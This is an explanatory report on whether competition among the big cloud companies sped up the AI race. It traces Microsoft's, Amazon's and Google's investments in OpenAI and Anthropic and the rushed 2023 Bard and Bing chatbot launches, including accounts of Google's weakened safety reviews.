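# Does competition between the big cloud companies speed up the AI race?

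## What does it mean to say that cloud rivalry speeds up the AI race?

Microsoft, Google and Amazon are the three largest cloud computing companies, which rent out computing power over the internet. Each has also built or financed one of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) models. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in 2019. Amazon and Google later bought stakes in OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and Google also has its own laboratory, Google DeepMind. Microsoft and Google rushed out chatbots in early 2023, and the three companies together now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and chips. People who worry about this rivalry say it has made AI development faster and less careful. Sceptics say researchers and investors would have developed AI about as quickly without it.

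Much of the worry is about catastrophic risk, the chance of very large-scale harm from AI, including the loss of human control over it. Experts disagree about how large that chance is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts advised on, some risks from the most capable systems already cause documented harm, while others remain uncertain but could be severe. The October review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rated loss-of-control scenarios as only weakly plausible, but still recommended that governments keep watching as models gain autonomy. Asking whether cloud rivalry increases the risk does not require agreement on its size, since even a small risk can grow.

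### Why labs depend on cloud companies

A hyperscaler is a company that runs very large data centres and rents out their computing power. The biggest are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud; Oracle, IBM and CoreWeave are smaller competitors. AWS held about 30% of the world market in 2025 and Google about 13%, according to *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026). Banks, hospitals and start-ups use these services so they don't have to own servers. They usually pay only for what they use. For AI work, they pay an hourly price for each graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI calculation. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that the AI part of the business is hard to measure because hyperscalers do not publish separate accounts for it, and that ordinary cloud services probably still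 bring in most of the revenue.

Frontier labs are the organisations that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A model consists of a huge collection of numbers. To train it, engineers run examples through it and adjust the numbers a little each time to improve the results. This takes so many calculations that engineers divide the work among thousands of chips, which need fast networking to exchange partial results constantly, as well as cooling and a great deal of electricity. Every answer the finished model gives takes further calculation, called inference, so the cost of running the model grows with the number of users. In the AI field, "compute" means the chips, data centres and electricity needed for training and inference.

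OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, released in 2019, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The paper also estimates that building a cluster of chips costs roughly ten times as much as carrying out a single frontier training run on it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the training cost of the models of April 2024 at close to $1 billion, and expected $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. At that ratio, a lab that wanted to own its machines would have needed tens of billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. Renting spares a lab this up-front spending on long-lasting equipment, known as capital expenditure or capex, but makes it dependent on whoever owns the machines.

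*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff study that draws on internal company documents, gives the clearest evidence of how much AI labs depend on cloud companies. One cloud company had written that the quality of AI results was "mostly constrained by the amount of AI training computing resources". In 2023 some developers reportedly waited months for servers with AI chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were also designing their own AI chips. As of January 2025 these chips were not for sale, so labs had to rent them through the cloud of the company that designed them. Software written for one kind of chip may not run on another, so switching to another cloud company takes time.

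By late 2026 the big cloud companies were investing in AI developers, supplying them with computing power and competing with them. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI and its primary cloud supplier. Under an agreement that Microsoft announced in April 2026, its licence to OpenAI's technology is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell through any cloud. OpenAI's models reached Google Cloud in October, which put them on all three big platforms, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026). Anthropic's investors include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Fortune (2026). It rents computing power from the first three and from SpaceX, among others, as an analyst explains in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. Anthropic's share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes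 a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". All three cloud companies also build their own models. Microsoft was replacing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with its own to cut costs, Wheatley (2026) reported in *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models*.

### Why a cloud company might want a flagship model

A flagship model is the leading AI model that a cloud company offers its customers, whether its own or a partner's. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as "the flagship AI products of competing cloud infrastructure empires". That wording is strong, given how many clouds each lab now uses, but big cloud companies have good commercial reasons to want such a product.

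One reason cloud companies offer AI models is to attract customers. A business that wants AI in its software usually pays to use an existing model instead of training one, often through the cloud where it already keeps its data. DoorDash, the delivery company, runs a voice assistant on models it uses through AWS. Large customers also commit to spending a certain amount with their cloud company, and Google Cloud's customers can count purchases of OpenAI's models towards that commitment. *OpenAI’s AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy To Drive ‘Scale’* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Colleen Kapase, who manages OpenAI's partnerships, as saying that cloud providers have "massive loyal customer bases" with large budgets already committed. This gives the labs a sales channel. Anthropic made 48% of its revenue between January and September 2026 through its cloud providers, according to *What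 enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026).

A lab is also a very large customer for a cloud company, which earns nothing from an empty data centre. The partnerships that the FTC staff examined required the labs to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud. One cloud company listed this commitment first among its strategic reasons for the deal. Another reasoned that it risked little by building for its partner, because if the partner ran out of money, the cloud company could use the machines itself or rent them to somebody else, though this holds only as long as somebody else wants them.

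The least obvious reason is that a demanding lab shows engineers what to build next. In June 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and chief financial officer, Amy Hood, asked the board to approve the first investment in OpenAI. Their memo, made public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, argued in part that Azure needed a "frontier AI workload", GeekWire reported from the trial. This meant a customer whose demands would reveal what the platform lacked. Google already had such a customer in its own researchers. Another document, which the FTC quotes without naming the company, called the information from a partner lab a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure".

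Some of these motives have weakened more than others. When every large cloud sells OpenAI's models, offering them no longer sets one cloud apart. Gao (2026), in *Behind Microsoft's AI strategy to sharpen platform edge*, observed in July that Microsoft had stopped presenting AI as a race to build the best model and now presented itself as the place where customers choose among many. A company with that strategy still wants labs to use its cloud, but it has less reason to care which lab is ahead.

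### The claim in three links

Researchers use the term "race dynamics" for a situation in which each developer moves faster or takes more risk because rivals might get ahead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that if one company cuts back on safety work to save time, the others feel pressure to do the same, so they all invest less in safety than they would like while their relative positions barely change. OpenAI warned in its charter of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025).

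To blame cloud rivalry for race dynamics is to make three separate claims:

1. Rivalry between cloud companies brings more money to AI than would otherwise come.
2. That money, and the pressure to keep up, make development or release faster.
3. Faster work leaves less time for safety.

The argument depends on all three claims, and any one could be false even if the other two are true. For example, extra money might only raise chip prices, or a lab might use it both to move faster and to test more thoroughly.

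Whether rivalry brought the money depends partly on motive. Internal documents in which executives cite a rival cloud's progress as their reason to invest would support the claim, and so would investments that closely follow a competitor's move. But the claim also depends on what would have happened without the rivalry, which is harder to establish. If venture capitalists, chipmakers or governments would have supplied similar sums, or if a cloud company with no serious competitor would have spent as much because customers wanted AI, then rivalry did little more than change who supplied the money.

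Cloud rivalry could speed up the AI race by making companies release products earlier or by helping labs improve what AI can do faster, and either can happen without the other. Evidence of earlier release would be launch dates that managers brought forward after a competitor's announcement. Evidence of faster development would be labs that were short of compute, received it from a cloud partner, and then progressed faster than the earlier trend. The claim would be weaker if progress is limited by something that money cannot quickly buy. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives reason to take that possibility seriously. The paper measures concentration at each stage of the supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of all firms' percentage market shares, so that ten equal firms score 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. Cloud computing scores 1,410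 and the use of frontier models about 1,150, both below the US agencies' threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. Advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, and a single company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. If those suppliers cannot expand quickly, bidding between cloud companies mostly determines who gets the chips, and the total supply grows only later, after high prices lead to the building of more factories.

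The best evidence on safety would come from inside the labs, and would show how many weeks they allowed for testing before and after competition intensified, whether they dropped planned tests, and whether managers overruled safety staff when a rival was about to launch. Steady or growing testing under strong competition would count against the claim, as would equally careless work at a lab with no close competitor. Researchers have also begun to run experiments. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move, so appetite for risk alone did not explain their choices. The game leaves out the regulators, lawsuits and customers that real companies face, but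 if real labs behave in the same way, the corner-cutting should come mainly from those that are trailing.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that competition can lead developers who each act sensibly for themselves to an outcome that is worse for everyone. But it denies that competition always reduces safety, because legal liability, agreements between companies and the commercial value of reliable products can all encourage safety. It concludes that competition's effect on safety has to be shown case by case.

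### Three races under one name

"The AI race" can mean any of three contests, and the role of the cloud companies varies among them.

In search and consumer chatbots, companies compete for the attention of ordinary users and earn money from it through subscriptions and advertising. Google shows adverts in the AI summaries above its search results, and Microsoft began putting them in its Bing chatbot in 2023. The rushed launches of that year were part of this competition. Amazon's cloud business had little to do with them, as Amazon has no web search engine to defend.

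Companies competing for cloud customers want a share of other businesses' technology budgets. Price, security and reliability matter as well as the quality of the models, and a company can do well by selling models that another company made.

The contest for the most capable AI is mainly between the labs. Part of its urgency comes from the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their own successors, so that a small lead might grow into a large one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to achieve recursive self-improvement. On his reading, the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails, and it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. A lab that believes this has a reason to hurry whether or not its cloud providers compete with one another.

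Evidence about one contest is of little use in judging another until someone shows how the two are connected. A chatbot that Microsoft rushed out to win users from Google is evidence of rivalry in search. It supports the claim that cloud rivalry speeds up the AI race only if the state of the cloud business influenced the decision to rush. A single document often contains more than one motive. The 2019 memo to Microsoft's board warned that Google had pulled ahead in AI research and also argued that Azure needed a demanding customer, so it raised concerns about both AI capability and the cloud business.

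## Did fear of rival clouds bring the money to the frontier labs?

Microsoft's internal papers are the best test of the first claim, that rivalry between cloud companies brought more money to AI, and they partly support it. Fear of a competitor helped persuade Microsoft to put its first billion dollars into OpenAI, but its executives wrote mostly about Google's lead in AI research. An earlier fear of losing OpenAI to Amazon's cloud had not persuaded them to pay. The evidence on Amazon's and Google's investments is thinner because it comes mainly from contracts, filings and public statements, which give the terms of a deal but seldom the reasons for it.

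Most of the Microsoft documents became public through lawsuits. Scott's 2019 email about Google surfaced in the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google (Confino, 2024). Most of the others come from Musk v. OpenAI, in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused it of abandoning its non-profit mission with Microsoft's help. In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late, without deciding whether they were true, and he said he would appeal (The Decoder, 2026). Musk's lawyers chose exhibits that supported his case. They were trying to prove that Microsoft was after money, so they had little reason to file emails about anything else. GeekWire, which went through more than 200 of the documents, calls them a partial record.

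### Microsoft's emails and memos

Amazon and Microsoft competed for OpenAI's business early on, though only for tens of millions of dollars. Amazon got there first. When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote to his team that AWS "seems to have sneaked in there". Microsoft won OpenAI over in 2016 with a steep discount. PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* reports that OpenAI paid $10 million for $60 million of Azure services, with GPU time at $0.24 an hour instead of the list price of $1.15. In a slide deck from August 2016, Microsoft presented the deal as a chance to move a well-known customer to Azure.

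In August 2017 Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder and now its chief executive, asked Microsoft for more computing, worth about $300 million at list prices, to train a system that could play the video game Dota 2 in teams. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, calculated that the deal would lose Microsoft about $150 million and called it "a non-starter". OpenAI took the project to Google.

In January 2018 Microsoft's executives debated whether to keep supporting OpenAI. Scott doubted that OpenAI was close to a breakthrough and complained that it treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". But he worried about bad publicity if OpenAI were to "storm off to Amazon in a huff". Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would leave for AWS and then produce a big innovation that Microsoft's competitors would share. No other emails from the case express fear of a rival cloud so directly,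 yet Microsoft still declined to expand the deal, so fear of Amazon alone did not bring the money.

Eighteen months later, Scott (2019) admitted in *Thoughts on OpenAI*, an email to Nadella and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates, that dismissing the AI labs' game-playing projects had been a mistake. When he looked into how far Microsoft was behind Google in training models, he "got very, very worried". He gave the example of BERT, a Google language model. Even with Google's design to work from, Microsoft needed about six months to train its own copy because its infrastructure was not good enough. Google had already had BERT for at least six months before Microsoft began, so it had a year to put the model into products and move on to larger ones. Nadella forwarded the email to Hood, the finance chief, to explain why he wanted the OpenAI deal.

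The email is good evidence that fear of a rival influenced the decision, but weaker evidence that cloud rivalry did. Scott was worried about Google Search, which had become better at answering questions, and Gmail, whose automatic text completion was "getting scarily good". The readable parts of the email never mention Google's cloud business, though much of it is redacted.

In their memo to the board that month, which asked for $1 billion, Scott and Hood also argued that Azure needed a "frontier AI workload". Scott warned the board that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results, and that building its own programme without OpenAI would be slow and risky, GeekWire reported. The memo is the strongest single document in favour of the first claim, but it doesn't show how much weight the directors gave each argument when they approved the investment.

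Several other things had changed since Microsoft's refusal in 2018. OpenAI had set up a company that could take investors' money and pay them limited profits, so Microsoft could now buy a stake. In 2018 Nadella had complained that Microsoft was only renting out hardware at a discount, but the new deal gave it exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a licence to sell OpenAI's technology. He also testified that he and Scott had come to see OpenAI's work on large language models as more promising than other research. According to TechCentral.ie's *Nadella to testify on role in OpenAI's founding* (2026), Musk's lawyers argued that Microsoft paid only once a profit seemed possible. Any of these changes could explain the new decision, and the documents are too incomplete to rank them.

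Nadella testified that Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI instead of backing OpenAI. If Gates had prevailed, Microsoft might still have spent more on AI out of fear of Google, but the money would have gone to its own researchers.

By April 2022 Nadella was worried about OpenAI itself. As Microsoft prepared to invest a further $10 billion, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM built a hugely successful personal computer in the 1980s but bought the operating system from Microsoft, which went on to dominate the industry. The danger in this comparison comes from the partner, so the email better explains why Microsoft wanted rights to OpenAI's technology than why it gave OpenAI more money. Nadella testified that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and needed to keep building its own knowledge, according to GeekWire.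 The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’* goes too far in taking the email as proof that he invested because he thought his company would die without OpenAI.

In January 2023, just before the chatbot launches, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo that projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. A footnote described a 20% annual increase from 2025, which would roughly double the figure in four years. The memo is strong evidence that Microsoft expected a profit. But according to the FTC staff study, $92 billion was also the reported limit on OpenAI's profit payments to Microsoft at the time, so it may have been the most Microsoft could earn rather than its best guess. Nadella told the court that the return could just as easily have been zero.

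Microsoft's fear of rivals was easier to see once it had something to lose. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered to hire him and his staff, which it estimated would cost about $25 billion. Nadella said in his deposition that the worst outcome would have been for them to leave and "go to our competition". He also objected to two candidates for OpenAI's new board, a former head of Google Cloud and a former Amazon director, because of their links to competitors. Altman returned to OpenAI within days, so Microsoft never had to spend the money.

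### How Amazon and Google bought into Anthropic

Musk did not sue Amazon or Google, so his case did not open their files in the same way. The FTC study drew on internal papers from both, but its published version removes the names.

Google invested $550 million in Anthropic in 2023 and agreed that October to invest up to $2 billion more, according to press reports that the FTC staff collected. Amazon had announced $8 billion in investments by November 2024. It paid this money between 2023 and 2025 in exchange for convertible notes, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which cites Amazon's quarterly report. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares at an agreed price. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) puts that price at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the loan. Anthropic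 sold shares to the public at $83 in November 2026.

The large investments came after Microsoft had committed $10 billion to OpenAI, as one would expect if Amazon and Google were responding to Microsoft. But they also came after ChatGPT had shown how many people wanted to use AI, which would have attracted investors even without a rival cloud, so timing alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The wish for a flagship model explains Amazon's investment better than Google's, because Google already had Google DeepMind and was developing its own Gemini models. By backing Anthropic, Google helped a competitor to Gemini. It had more to gain from selling Anthropic computing power and owning shares in it.

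Both companies invested far more in 2026. In April Amazon put in another $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain milestones (*Anthropic IPO Preview*). Documents filed for the share sale show that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). By the time Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion. Amazon owned 14.6% and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). If Amazon converted all its remaining notes into shares, its stake would rise to 23.6%.

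### From two camps to overlapping stakes

Until 2025, Microsoft backed OpenAI, while Amazon and Google backed Anthropic. This division broke down within about six months. In October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud work as part of a restructuring that left Microsoft with about 27% of OpenAI and a promise from OpenAI to spend $250 billion on Azure. Six days later, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with AWS. That November, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to spend $30 billion on Azure.

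On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion in the company, of which $35 billion depended on conditions that the announcement did not list. The two companies also added $100 billion over eight years to their AWS contract. Microsoft's exclusive arrangement with OpenAI ended in April.

The table below lists the main investments and each lab's related promises to buy computing power. The column of amounts should not be added up, because some amounts are upper limits and later totals include earlier payments.

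| Date | Investor → lab | Investment | Lab's cloud commitment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft → OpenAI | $1 billion | Azure as exclusive cloud | GeekWire |
| March 2021 | Microsoft → OpenAI | Up to $2 billion | Azure still exclusive | GeekWire |
| January 2023 | Microsoft → OpenAI | $10 billion | Azure still exclusive | GeekWire |
| 2023 | Google → Anthropic | Up to $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion | FTC |
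| 2023–2024 | Amazon → Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion for the first half; second half not stated | FTC |
| October 2024 | Microsoft → OpenAI | $750 million | None stated | FTC |
| October 2025 | Microsoft → OpenAI | Restructured stake of about 27% | $250 billion | GeekWire |
| November 2025 | Microsoft → Anthropic | Up to $5 billion | $30 billion | *Anthropic IPO Preview* |
| February 2026 | Amazon → OpenAI | $50 billion, $35 billion of it conditional | $100 billion over eight years, on top of $38 billion | OpenAI |
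| April 2026 | Amazon → Anthropic | $5 billion, and up to $20 billion more | At least $110 billion from May 2026 to April 2036 | *Anthropic IPO Preview*; Lichtenberg |
| November 2026 | Google → Anthropic | $10 billion, for a total of about $33 billion | At least $121.3 billion from April 2026 to July 2033 | Lichtenberg |
| November 2026 | Microsoft → Anthropic | Part of a $26 billion private share sale | None stated | Lichtenberg |

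Amazon and Microsoft have now each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the idea that each cloud company funds its own favored lab no longer fits. Competition between clouds may still attract money to the labs, because a lab that needs a huge amount of computing power can choose between suppliers, and a supplier can offer to invest as part of its bid, much as it might offer a discount. The large cloud contracts that accompanied Microsoft's investment in Anthropic and Amazon's in OpenAI are consistent with this, but neither company has published documents that would confirm it.

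Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud partners may put the needs of other labs they have invested in ahead of Anthropic's. These investments may also weaken competition between the labs, which could affect whether the labs could slow down together.

### How the money returns as cloud revenue

The FTC staff use the term "circular spending" for deals in which a lab has to spend much of a cloud company's investment on that company's own services. A simplified example, close in size to Amazon's first investment in Anthropic, shows how this works:

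1. A cloud company pays $4 billion for a stake in a lab.
2. The lab agrees to buy at least $4 billion of computing from the cloud company over several years.
3. The lab trains and runs its models there and pays the bills. The cloud company records the payments as revenue.
4. The cloud company has its $4 billion back and still owns the stake. What it has really spent is the cost of supplying the computing.

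If that cost is $2.5 billion, the cloud company has paid that much for a stake priced at $4 billion, while a venture capital fund would have to pay the full $4 billion. The arrangement therefore gives cloud companies a reason to invest more in labs than ordinary investors would. The advantage shrinks when computing power is scarce, because another customer could have paid for the servers the lab uses. Nadella said in court that Microsoft could not afford to build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so it had to divert computing power from its own AI teams.

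One of the companies in the FTC study had said publicly that its investment and the lab's cloud spending were separate matters, negotiated by different teams. FTC staff found internal documents suggesting that several companies regarded the two as linked. The study covers only three partnerships, relies on company information up to September 2024, and was not a formal economic analysis. It shows that invested money could return to the investors as cloud revenue, but it does not measure how much did.

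Later figures suggest that the circular part has become less important, at least at Anthropic. The company has promised to spend about six times as much with Amazon as Amazon has invested in it, and nearly four times as much with Google as Google has invested. Most of that money will have to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors. By October 2026, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz.

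Microsoft spent less on its stake in OpenAI than on data centres and running OpenAI's services. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the company's total spending related to OpenAI would exceed $100 billion by June 2026, including its $13 billion investment. He put direct revenue from the partnership at about $9.5 billion up to March 2025. The Information, a technology news site, estimated revenue of more than $30 billion for 2023 to 2025 by also counting related sales, such as those of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. By either estimate, Microsoft had spent much more than it had received, although it still owns data centres that other customers can use.

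### Profit, technology and a lack of other backers

Some of these investments would have made sense to a company with no cloud rivals. Before the 2019 deal, Hood noted that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from Azure sales than from its share of OpenAI's profits. Mira Murati, an OpenAI vice president in 2022, testified that Altman told staff that year that Microsoft wanted to see $100 million in revenue before making its next investment. When Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in an interview published by the company that the lab would be "one of the very big winners". He was unlikely to say anything else while announcing the investment, but the expectation was reasonable. At the price of Anthropic's share sale, Amazon and Google had together made a paper gain of about $260 billion on that company. These gains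 resulted from AI's success, so they cannot prove what either company expected in 2023.

Cloud companies also wanted access to the labs' technology. The partnerships in the FTC study gave them intellectual property and performance data from the labs' models, and Microsoft now has a licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032. But this motive is hard to separate from rivalry. Microsoft wanted OpenAI's technology in 2019 largely because Google had something similar and Microsoft did not. A company with no competitor might also have wanted it, but probably less urgently.

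Nadella also told the jury that Microsoft had taken an enormous risk on a young lab that nobody else was willing to fund. Microsoft was a defendant, so he had a reason to make its role sound generous. But it did supply 85% of the capital from OpenAI's outside partners under the 2019 agreement. Others had shown some interest. The LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman was investing in OpenAI's new company, and both Amazon and Google had supplied the lab with computing power. Someone else might eventually have funded it. If Nadella was right about 2019, OpenAI depended heavily on Microsoft's money, but Microsoft was not bidding against another cloud company when it decided to invest.

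## What happened when Microsoft and Google rushed out chatbots in early 2023?

In February and March 2023 Microsoft and Google each released a chatbot over the objections of some of their own staff. The episode is good evidence that competition can rush a release and weaken the safety checks before it. It is weaker evidence about cloud rivalry, because the two companies were competing mainly over web search, and Google began to hurry because of ChatGPT, a consumer product from an AI lab.

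Journalists supplied most of the evidence about decisions inside the companies, and many of the employees they interviewed stayed anonymous. The two most detailed early accounts appeared in April 2023. Bloomberg interviewed 18 current and former Google workers for an investigation that Insurance Journal also published as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). The New York Times interviewed 15 current and former Microsoft and Google employees for an article that Communications Today reprinted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. People who disliked the launches had more reason to talk to reporters, but both outlets also saw internal documents and printed the companies' replies.

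### Google's caution before ChatGPT

Google could have released a chatbot well before it did. In 2020 it announced one called Meena but decided it was too risky to release, three people told The New York Times. In August 2022 it let consumers try a limited version of a newer system, LaMDA, through an app called AI Test Kitchen. Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer who had come to believe that LaMDA was sentient, said Google had planned a full release by the end of that year. His account appears in *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), The Philadelphia Inquirer's version of a Washington Post article.

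Safety was only one of Google's reasons to wait. Chatbots often got facts wrong, and Google might be liable for harmful answers given in its own name. A single answer also leaves less room for adverts than a page of links. Some employees complained that managers held products back mainly for fear of bad publicity, which Microsoft and Meta had already suffered. Microsoft withdrew a chatbot called Tay within a day in 2016, after users got it to produce racist messages. Meta pulled Galactica, a tool that summarised scientific research, after three days in November 2022.

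Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's ethical AI team until the company forced her out in 2020, told The Washington Post that Google had moved slowly because it had no strong business reason to risk its reputation. If she was right, Google's caution was likely to end once a serious competitor appeared.

### From ChatGPT to Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people used it in its first five days. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told the Post that the technology was not necessarily better than what Google and Meta had. But the public liked it, and commentators soon predicted the end of Google Search.

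In December 2022 Google's leaders declared a "code red", Bloomberg reported. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later denied declaring one, according to Briefly's *Google is now the best at AI*. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told a council of research and safety executives that Pichai was pushing hard for releases and that they should fast-track AI projects. WIRED reported in March 2025, after interviewing more than 50 current and former employees, that Google gave Sissie Hsiao, a vice president, 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT. Hsiao told WIRED that the company wanted "quality over speed, but fast", according to Quartz.

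Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. The next day Microsoft showed nearly 100 journalists and analysts a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology (Oreskovic, 2023, *4 key takeaways after using Microsoft's OpenAI-powered search*). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance". Some bravado was natural because he was promoting a product, but few executives have said so openly that they wanted to provoke a competitor.

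In a Google advertisement, the chatbot Bard mistakenly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by as much as 9% in a day, wiping out about $100 billion of its value, while Microsoft's rose 3%, according to Tercek in *The AI Arms Race intensifies the bizarre dynamics*. Google employees complained that the company had rushed the announcement to get ahead of Microsoft.

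Microsoft's demonstration had errors too, but they came to light about a week later. Gordon (2023) reported in *Google wasn’t the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo* that Bing got several figures wrong when it summarised the clothing company Gap's financial results. Investors had punished Google for one visible error, which gave it a commercial reason to be careful. It still opened Bard to some users on 21 March, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Google had kept its chatbots from general release for more than two years. After ChatGPT appeared, it announced one in 68 days and opened it to the public in 111.

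The pressure on Google lasted into the spring. Tercek wrote that in April The New York Times reported "panic" at Google because Samsung was threatening to make Bing the default search engine on its phones. That month Google merged its two AI research organisations, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind. DeepMind, a London lab that Google had bought in 2014 for about $500 million, had been very independent until then, according to Bouchard. Google put DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, in charge of the combined lab, which concentrated on large language models.

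The merger is the best sign in this episode that competition over products also affected research. Google had treated language models as one project among many, and now it organised its main lab around them. It had tolerated the duplication between its two labs for almost a decade and ended it five months after ChatGPT's release, though it might have done so eventually anyway.

### Safety reviews at Google

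Google scored its products' readiness in several categories before release. In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led the group that checked products against Google's AI principles, told her staff that they might have to compromise to speed up launches. Products still had to score 100% on child safety. According to Bloomberg, she said that on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something". Google also proposed a "green lane" that would shorten the assessment of possible harms. Employees said its leaders believed that the public would forgive a product's faults if Google called it an "experiment".

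One Google employee who tried Bard reported that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and another said its scuba-diving answers could cause injury or death. In February an employee posted a message asking Google not to launch Bard because it was "worse than useless". Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed.

For the final review in March, two members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking the launch, people familiar with the process told The New York Times. They said Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled the evaluation.

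Gennai disputes these accounts. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who chose to go ahead with a limited experiment with extra safeguards and disclaimers. She told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions in their document.

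In her replies, Gennai did not deny that reviewers objected or that she edited their evaluation. The dispute is over whether her edits hid the danger from the decision-makers. The original and edited documents would settle this, but neither outlet published them. An anonymous former employee later gave a similar account in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*. This adds little evidence because the former employee may be one of the people who had already spoken to the newspapers.

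Google said responsible AI remained a top priority and that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these internal debates. Some of its employees told Bloomberg that the checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager, saw "some positive changes" in the code red. Another former employee said that before the code red, even Google's own engineers had struggled to access its best models.

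Google's ethics reviews were already patchy before ChatGPT. Two employees told Bloomberg that most of the company's products did not need one. The exceptions were research papers, sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children, and products and customer deals at Google Cloud. The part of Google that competed with AWS and Azure therefore had a regular review process that most consumer products lacked. Competition weakened a system that was already optional in many places, so Google might have launched its chatbot with little scrutiny even without a race.

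### Microsoft, GPT-4 and "Sydney"

Microsoft had planned a chatbot for Bing before ChatGPT existed. The New York Times reported that Nadella tried OpenAI's newest model in the summer of 2022, decided the technology was ready and pushed every product team to use it. A few months earlier, ethicists and other employees had warned in internal documents that such a chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken people's critical thinking.

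OpenAI gave Microsoft only a few weeks' notice before releasing ChatGPT, and some Microsoft employees worried that it would overshadow the new Bing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Business Standard. Others thought Microsoft could learn from how the public used it. OpenAI in turn warned Microsoft not to launch Bing's chatbot unfinished, according to the headline of IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*, so in this case the cloud company was in more of a hurry than the lab it had financed.

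According to GeekWire, the Bing preview ran on an early version of GPT-4 from the day it opened, but Microsoft confirmed this only when OpenAI released GPT-4 five weeks later. People who tried Bing in February could not know they were testing an unreleased model.

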